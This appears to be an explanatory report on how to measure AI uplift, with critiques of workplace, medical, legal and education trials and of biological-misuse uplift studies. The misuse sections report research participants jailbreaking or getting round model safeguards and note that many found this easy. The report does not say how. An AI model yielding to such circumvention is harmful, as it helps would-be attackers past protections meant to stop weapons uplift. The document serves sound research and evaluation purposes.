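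The experiment measured what Copilot added to the AI that people already used. If control workers were drafting emails with ChatGPT, Copilot's measured effect would be smaller than the effect of having AI compared with having none. The researchers tracked only Copilot, so they could not tell how much other AI either group used. Some control workers also obtained Copilot licences, which made the two groups more alike and reduced the difference between them.

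Access to Copilot cut the time people spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7 hours before the experiment. Dillon and colleagues estimated that the saving was 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks because they had been given access. Time spent in meetings did not change significantly.

The larger figure is calculated as if only regular Copilot users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. Neither figure measures productivity, because the researchers could see how long people spent on email but not what they wrote or what they did with the time they saved.

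Use also varied between firms. The average worker with access used Copilot in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their previous working habits did. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may explain this, but they had no data on either. Some firms offered introductory training, so part of Copilot's effect may depend on instruction that other firms did not provide.

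The treatment can clearly include pressure from management as well as the AI itself. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. Engineers could raise that number by working harder or by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so a rise would not show how much the AI had contributed.

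### Minutes saved in the British civil service

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 British government employees in the last three months of 2024 and reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered 1,000 licences over the same months and found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity. The department took part in the larger trial, so the difference in findings probably comes more from the methods than from the tool.

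The 26-minute figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users estimated how much time Copilot saved them by choosing from a list of ranges. The highest range was more than an hour. The Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting the highest as 60 minutes. The survey had no comparison group, and users had to imagine how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

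The survey also seems to have missed many non-users of the tool. Only 2% of respondents never used it, but usage data show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If those people saved no time and had responded in proportion to their numbers, the average time saved would have been about 21 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade also relied heavily on self-reports, but treated them more cautiously. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. Analysts counted a task as time lost if the person did not use Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This keeps unnecessary work from inflating the savings, but it also treats every new task as worthless. The diaries still showed small savings for most kinds of task.

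The search for productivity effects was much smaller. The evaluators interviewed six colleagues without Copilot, who had not noticed any productivity gain among its users. They also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five without it. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, people made slides more than seven minutes faster with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Groups this small could easily miss a useful gain, so the results don't show that Copilot had no effect. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers, who may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

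A later evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions used a larger comparison group. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day in a trial with 3,549 staff. Users also rated their job satisfaction and the quality of their work higher than non-users did. But the department had not allocated licences at random and had no data from before the trial, so users might have been more satisfied even without Copilot (Technology Record, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*).

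### Comparing one model with another

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR tried this after the problems with its second experiment, in a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants all had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

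This design gives people less reason to refuse and stops them from withholding tasks. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task with a clear numerical goal may suit a stronger model unusually well.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a sudden ban to compare models on developers' own work. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

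Because the ban applied to everyone, developers could not avoid it by declining to take part or holding back tasks. But the outcome was a crude measure of productivity. Developers were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged their own pull requests in 95% of cases, so a merge rarely meant that somebody else had judged the work good enough. Developers also had Fable 5 for only three days before the ban, and used it for just 27% of their pull requests in the two weeks after it returned. A model could save hours on each task without changing this result much.

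Researchers can also try to measure AI's effect on a whole organisation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) recounts that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That share depends on a judgement about how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, since there is no comparable company working without it. Outsiders can't easily check the judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

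## How does the result change with the comparison group?

When METR gave everyone an AI model and varied which one, it could no longer measure how much AI helps compared with no AI. Any choice of comparison group leaves some questions unanswered in this way. In studies with several comparison groups, the same AI can look very helpful, slightly helpful, or more accurate alone than when people use it, depending on which groups are compared.

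### Four ways to diagnose a difficult case

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model adapted for medical diagnosis. Twenty physicians worked on 302 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case, and each first listed up to ten possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using web searches and the usual reference works, and the other revised theirs using AMIE. AMIE also produced its own list.

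The correct diagnosis appeared in 33.6% of the unaided lists, 44.5% of those revised with search, 51.8% of those revised with AMIE and 59.1% of AMIE's own lists.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Result for physicians with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with no aid | Do physicians do better with AMIE than with only the case report? | 18.2 points higher |
| Physicians with search | Does AMIE help more than search does? | 7.3 points higher |
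| AMIE alone | Do physicians improve on AMIE's own list? | 7.3 points lower |

A hospital whose physicians already look things up should expect a gain from AMIE closer to 7 points (over search) than 18 (over the unaided list). The 18-point figure also includes the benefit of a second attempt, since every physician made the unaided list first. Comparing AMIE with search avoids this problem, because both groups were revising an earlier list and both took just over seven minutes.

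The comparison with search still doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. Physicians with AMIE opened the conversation with a suggested question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for each, and the search group had no equivalent (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023, preprint). Physicians with AMIE also wrote slightly longer lists, averaging 7.6 diagnoses versus 6.9 with search, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. Physicians' top diagnosis was right in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. AMIE seems to have helped them think of more possibilities, but not to choose between them any better than search did.

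AMIE users added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of about 21 percentage points. Search users added it in 37 and dropped it in 12, a net gain of about 8. AMIE's advantage over search is therefore 12 points when measured by improvement but about 7 when measured by final accuracy, so the AMIE group must also have started about 5 points behind.

A gain should always be stated with its comparison group. "AMIE raised accuracy by 18 points" is incomplete without "compared with the same physicians' unaided first attempts". The same applies to misuse studies, which often compare AI with internet access alone, and to risk policies, which have to choose a baseline.

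### How alone is the AI?

A comparison with the AI alone can have its own method-versus-medium confound, because somebody has to decide what to ask the AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnoses, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for the physicians who used it. But the researchers had written and refined a prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians had to devise their own. The AI-alone score therefore reflects GPT-4 used by people who had worked out how to prompt it for these cases.

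This could explain why the physicians gained so little, but so could a reluctance to abandon their first ideas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) then gave 70 physicians more help with the method. It used cases from the earlier trial and the same scoring system, but built instructions for diagnostic work into a custom version of GPT-4 and showed physicians how to paste in the whole case. Physicians who consulted the AI before answering averaged 85%. Those who answered first, using their usual resources, averaged 75%, which rose to 82% when they revised their answers after seeing the AI's opinion. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

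Better instructions may therefore have closed most of the gap between physicians with AI and AI alone. The evidence is indirect, because the two trials involved different physicians and took place a year apart. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may also have come from looking at the case again. No group revised its answers without AI, so this effect can't be separated from the effect of AI.

### When people do worse than the model they are using

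The gap was far wider when members of the public used AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios describing symptoms they might have at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's.

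Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which works out to nearly half of its answers compared with about a third.

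A company that reported only how the models did alone could describe them as excellent medical advisers. A study comparing AI users with people who had no help might also have found a benefit, but here the control group's usual sources were good enough that no benefit appeared.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, so some of the loss occurred before users had to choose an answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's opening message left out important information in 16 of them. Users also failed to report many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

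*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests on ready-made cases skip the work of turning a patient's vague concerns into a usable description. On this view, the models had an easier task alone than with users. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with a language model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. So even a test that includes a conversation can overstate how well real people will do.

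These models date from 2024, and current ones may be much better at asking for missing details. The experiment still shows why a model's score alone is not a substitute for measuring how well people perform when they use it.

### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

The same pattern appears across many other tasks. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, they found human augmentation, in which people do better with AI than without it, but not human-AI synergy, in which the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

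Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and analyse new studies for an update covering only generative AI.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

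The figures are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.53 would put the average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it. Both results in the update are statistically significant.

The two rows come from different sets of experiments, so they cannot simply be combined. The update includes 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 of these also include a measurement of the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks where they expect it to do well. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular job.

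Choosing the better of two measured scores also sets the standard slightly too high. Suppose that people, AI and the combination are all equally good. Each measured average will be a little too high or too low by chance. The higher of the averages for people and AI will usually be too high, so the combination will tend to fall short of it. If each average is as uncertain as that of a group of 50 people, this bias is about 0.08 standard deviations. It is smaller when people are clearly better than the AI, or the reverse. The bias could therefore explain part of the 0.35 shortfall, but probably not most of it.

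A more important reason is that people don't always know when to accept the AI's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted its answer only 64% of the time. Supporting citations made physicians more likely to accept both good and bad advice. They resisted 92% of wrong answers without a citation but only 35% of those with one. A physician who accepted all the good advice and none of the bad would do better than either the model or an unaided physician.

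At the insurance company, handlers without the template averaged 50 marks alone and 60 with the chatbot. If the chatbot alone would average 66, handlers are making its reports worse, but if it would average 55, handlers are improving them. The 10-mark gain is the same in both cases, so the company can't know which is true until it tests the chatbot alone. That test matters only if the company could let a chatbot write reports by itself. If the law or its customers require a person to take responsibility for each report, people alone are the more useful comparison.

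### One AI tool against another

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared two AI tools with each other and with no AI. The experiment involved 127 law students and six realistic tasks, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks with no AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The o1-preview model reasons through a problem before answering, while Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them.

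Both o1-preview and Vincent improved quality on four of the six tasks. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), the gains on those tasks were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations (invented facts or sources). Work done with Vincent contained 3, about as many as students produced without AI.

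Comparing the two tools with each other reveals more about what each can do than comparing either with no AI. Students knew when they had an AI, which may have affected their effort or confidence. Typing a request to any chatbot may also have made them think about what the task required. These effects should be similar for both tools, so they largely cancel out when the tools are compared.

Suppose the insurance company tries two chatbots, and handlers average 60 marks with one, 57 with the other and 50 with neither. If having any chatbot adds 5 marks by making people plan their reports, the better chatbot's answers account for only 5 marks of its 10-mark gain over no chatbot. Planning doesn't affect the 3-mark gap between the chatbots, provided both encourage it equally.

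That condition did not fully hold in the legal experiment. Vincent supplies ready-made prompts suited to the user's documents and task, whereas students using o1-preview wrote their own. The tools therefore differed in method as well as underlying technology, and Schwarcz and colleagues could not say how much the ready-made prompts contributed. A cleaner design offers different models through the same interface, as Bean and colleagues did, without telling participants which one they have.

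Bean's results also show the limits of comparing models only with each other. Tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but neither model's users did detectably better or worse than the control group. A gap between models can thus disappear when people use them. A study that compared only the three models would also have missed the most important finding, that people named conditions better without any of them.

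Comparing tools across separate experiments is even riskier. In Choi and colleagues' earlier trial, GPT-4 improved legal work only slightly, and the paper on the newer experiment concludes that reasoning models represent "a difference in kind" from models like GPT-4. That may well be right, but the newer experiment did not include GPT-4, and it used different students and tasks. Its larger gains could partly reflect tasks that suit AI better.

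### After the AI is taken away

All the comparisons so far measure people while they have the AI. Taking it away before the final test changes the question to whether using AI has left people better or worse at working without it.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. Participants had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

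| Gain for the AI group, in standard deviations | Less educated participants | More educated participants |
|---|---|---|
| While they had the AI | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| After losing it | 0.17 | 0.07 (could be chance) |

The AI also narrowed the gap between the two education groups from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. In the follow-up, more educated participants were again clearly ahead, by 0.20 among those who had used the AI group's version of the task. For an employer, then, education hardly matters for this work, but only while the AI is available.

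The two scores come from different tests, so they don't show that less educated participants kept 14% of their gain. The main task rewarded good writing as well as a correct diagnosis, while the follow-up mostly tested whether people understood and remembered the problem. The small follow-up gain counts against the worry that people who let AI do the work will understand it less than people who struggle through it alone, since the AI group did no worse on average.

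That average may hide differences in how participants worked. Among those who asked the AI for a lot of help, quick and slow workers scored about equally well on the main task, but the slow workers scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up. The extra time may have helped them absorb the AI's answer, but participants chose how long to take, so the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious.

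Differences in training are unlikely to explain the main result. Only the AI group received a tutorial, but it covered how to use the assistant, with practice on an unrelated exercise. The measured gain is probably too small, because an estimated 13% of the control group used AI despite being told not to.

The follow-up cannot show whether anyone became better at solving business problems, because it asked about a problem that participants had just worked on rather than a new one. The same caution applies to a later trial with about 100 law students, in which those who used AI early on did better afterwards without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz, who co-wrote the study, attributes the improvement to a stronger grasp of the relevant law. That knowledge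 could help students with the next task on the same subject, but it might not help them with a different area of law.

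## Does AI add more than internet search on tasks related to misuse?

Misuse research began with demonstrations that had no comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify them.

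The exercise shows what a chatbot would tell a beginner, but not what the beginner could have found by searching the web. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) has the same problem. It argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

### The first comparisons with internet search

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, made one of the first such comparisons for RAND, a US research institute. They asked teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning an attack. The main comparison had 12 teams and four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random. Each person could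 work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Every team, including those without an AI assistant, received the same two-page guide to using one.

Four experts rated the plans' biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others rated their operational feasibility on the same scale. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings so that a plan had to do well on both to score highly. Plans averaged 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a language model. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point, so the trial could have missed a gain of up to 0.8 points. No plan reached the range the experts considered satisfactory.

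One team's attitude could noticeably change the result because there were so few teams. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it scored lower than the other three internet-only teams. Excluding that scenario increases the AI teams' shortfall from 0.22 points to 0.56.

The result also depends on the models' safeguards. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its restrictions and checking its answers. We can therefore learn little from the trial about what the same models could have added without safeguards.

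Mouton and colleagues also tested three extra teams with different skills. Two had little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third lowest of the 15. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals), and its plan ranked highest. From the chat logs and interviews, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the high score came mainly from the team's careful reading of academic papers. Only four experts rated this plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. None of the extra teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar skills, so we can't tell from their scores what AI added.

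RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone was trained to use language models. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks. Most took about three hours, and two did not finish. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

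Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. Neither group worked faster with GPT-4.

The experts' larger gain from AI could come from their knowledge or from the less restricted model they used. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards.

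Scoring may have affected the results too. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to write long answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a relevant detail and not write it down. Completeness scores could therefore rise even if people found out nothing more. Walsh points out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones when accuracy was scored. One useful hint near the start could raise a score a lot, while help with later steps might not show up.

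### The dispute over OpenAI's significance threshold

OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for running many tests. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm if nothing has any effect. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests, and correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

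Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it is meant for researchers who search through many results for anything striking, whereas OpenAI had one question from the start, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it.

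Marcus's main argument is good, but the two supporting points are weaker. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results aren't independent. If chance had put the better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on every task. As for the single task, if five of the 50 experts would have reached the concerning score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

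OpenAI noted that statistical methods usually aim to prevent false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do more harm. GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little, but a significance test can't show whether 0.88 points would make any difference to an attacker.

### Trials by AI developers

Anthropic later ran trials with novices as part of its safety testing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time and for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

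Random assignment does not reliably balance skill between groups that small. If two of ten participants are unusually good researchers, dividing the ten at random into two groups of five puts both in the same group 44% of the time. The AI could then appear to help or hurt substantially even if it had no effect.

Keeping AI away from the control group has also become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic for the idea of limiting control participants to "2023 level online resources". But search engines now include AI features and many web pages contain AI-written text, so participants can get help from AI without opening a chatbot. They can also use a commercial chatbot at home and bring back what they learned. Either form of contamination would usually make the AI's measured effect too small.

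### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a larger study. They tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult questions and computer exercises. Accuracy was just over 17% among novices who could use language models and about 5% among those who had only the internet.

The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of nearly 18%, about three and a half times the original. The distinction matters more when success is common. The same odds ratio would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

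The study used a different design for each of its two groups of participants. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the six sets of written questions, alternating between working with and without AI from one task to the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the two sets of longer exercises, usually one exercise each, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

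Alternating conditions means that differences in ability can't explain the result for the written questions, because the same people worked with and without the AI. But it also means that the evidence from six of the eight sets comes from just ten people. They may have remembered what they learned from the AI when they next worked without it, which would make the measured gain smaller than the real one. Some participants had already tested language models or written prompts for them, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI.

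Participants knew whether they had AI, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations could have affected the results. Sham-AI experiments give little reason to think that optimism alone could more than triple accuracy. It is harder to rule out that participants without AI did worse because they were discouraged. Most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a very hard question without AI. They could stop after half an hour without substantive progress, so AI may also have raised scores by keeping people working for longer.

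The control group used a search setting that hid AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. A few participants found some of the published questions online in full, and the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

### The 13-hour exercise

The limit of "up to 13 hours" applied to only one of the eight question sets, a long design problem in virology. Four sets allowed an hour and a half per question, and the others allowed four to six hours per task. The 13-hour problem was also the only set in which AI did not help. Participants averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

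Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the scientific paper that the exercise drew on. Participants only had to interpret the right source, not find it. In effect, the exercise had a matched-guidance control. If that explanation is right, much of the AI's value on the other tasks may have come from finding information that a well-chosen reading list could also have supplied.

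The evidence for this is thin, though. Only about 15 people did the exercise, and the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version. The exercise also differed from the other tasks in length and subject. A better test would give the key paper to half of the participants in each condition.

### Novices, experts and the models alone

Experts had answered four of the question sets using the internet but no AI. Novices with AI outscored them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts averaged 22.2%. On questions about working with human pathogens, novices averaged 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with AI, while experts averaged 31.0%. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

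The comparison also gave novices more time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90 on these three tests. Novices without AI hardly improved their scores with the extra time, but experts know what to look for and might have used another hour much better. The results show that novices with AI and plenty of time can beat hurried experts, but they don't establish that AI makes up for expertise.

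Language models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. These novices had access to several models and often seemed unsure what to do when the answers differed. Models also did better alone than their users did in a study where members of the public used chatbots for medical advice. Those users did no better than the control group, whereas the novices with AI did much better than theirs.

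The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But they used only 18 of the questions, so the difference is little more than one correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam was also one of the two sets whose questions some participants had found online.

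The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past safeguards. That figure counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty. Some may have run into refusals without mentioning them, so the figure is weaker evidence about safeguards than a direct count of refused requests.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person who can answer questions correctly on a screen may not be able to do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far, with 153 novices working in a laboratory. Earlier laboratory studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, were small or short.

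The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from late June to late August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

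Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups after everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models. The course covered prompting and how to deal with false answers, but used no examples from the study. The 76 people in one group had only the internet, and the 77 in the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

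Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

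### What the design rules out

Hong and colleagues removed many of the differences that complicate other studies. Both groups had the same training, the same hours and the same lack of laboratory guidance. Participants could use the study's computers only during sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a human expert. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

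Attendance was high, averaging 37 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues counted people who left early as not having succeeded, which kept the randomly assigned groups intact. They also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each group. Of these, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded in growing cells, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). That result needs more caution because AI might have affected who kept coming, although the equal numbers make a large bias less likely.

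The two groups also reported similar effort, with both averaging 5.7 in the first week, and 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without it in the last. The AI group was no more frustrated than the control group, so there is little sign that people without AI gave up out of disappointment. Four members of the control group admitted occasionally using AI for the study, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

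Participants knew which group they were in. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Because everyone took the course, the trial measured the effect of AI on people with four hours of general training, not on people with months of practice or with instructions written for these tasks. Hong and colleagues think that more proficient novices might have benefited more from the models. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed in growing cells. This doesn't rule out a benefit from heavier use, because people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

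### A null result with little statistical power

The trial found no significant difference in its main measure, but it had little chance of finding one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only nine people finished the central three. The researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. It would therefore probably have missed a near doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% without AI to about 12% with it.

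Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that assumes AI's effects on them are related. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They put the probability that AI helps on a typical task at 85.5%. However, they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the 1.42 describes a hypothetical new task rather than any that participants did.

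The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A group that simply started more tasks would also be ahead at many of the later steps. Even so, help with getting started could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

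The available models also changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The result therefore averages over several models and is weighted towards the older ones. People who had already spent weeks on a failing approach had little time to benefit from a better model. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the trial doesn't set an upper limit on what AI can add now.

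### Why the two results differ

Both studies compared AI models from mid-2025 with internet search, but the desk study found a large benefit from AI and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers expressed their results.

| Result | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
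| Desk study, all questions | about 5% | just over 17% | about 12 | about 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Laboratory, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 14 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Laboratory, three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

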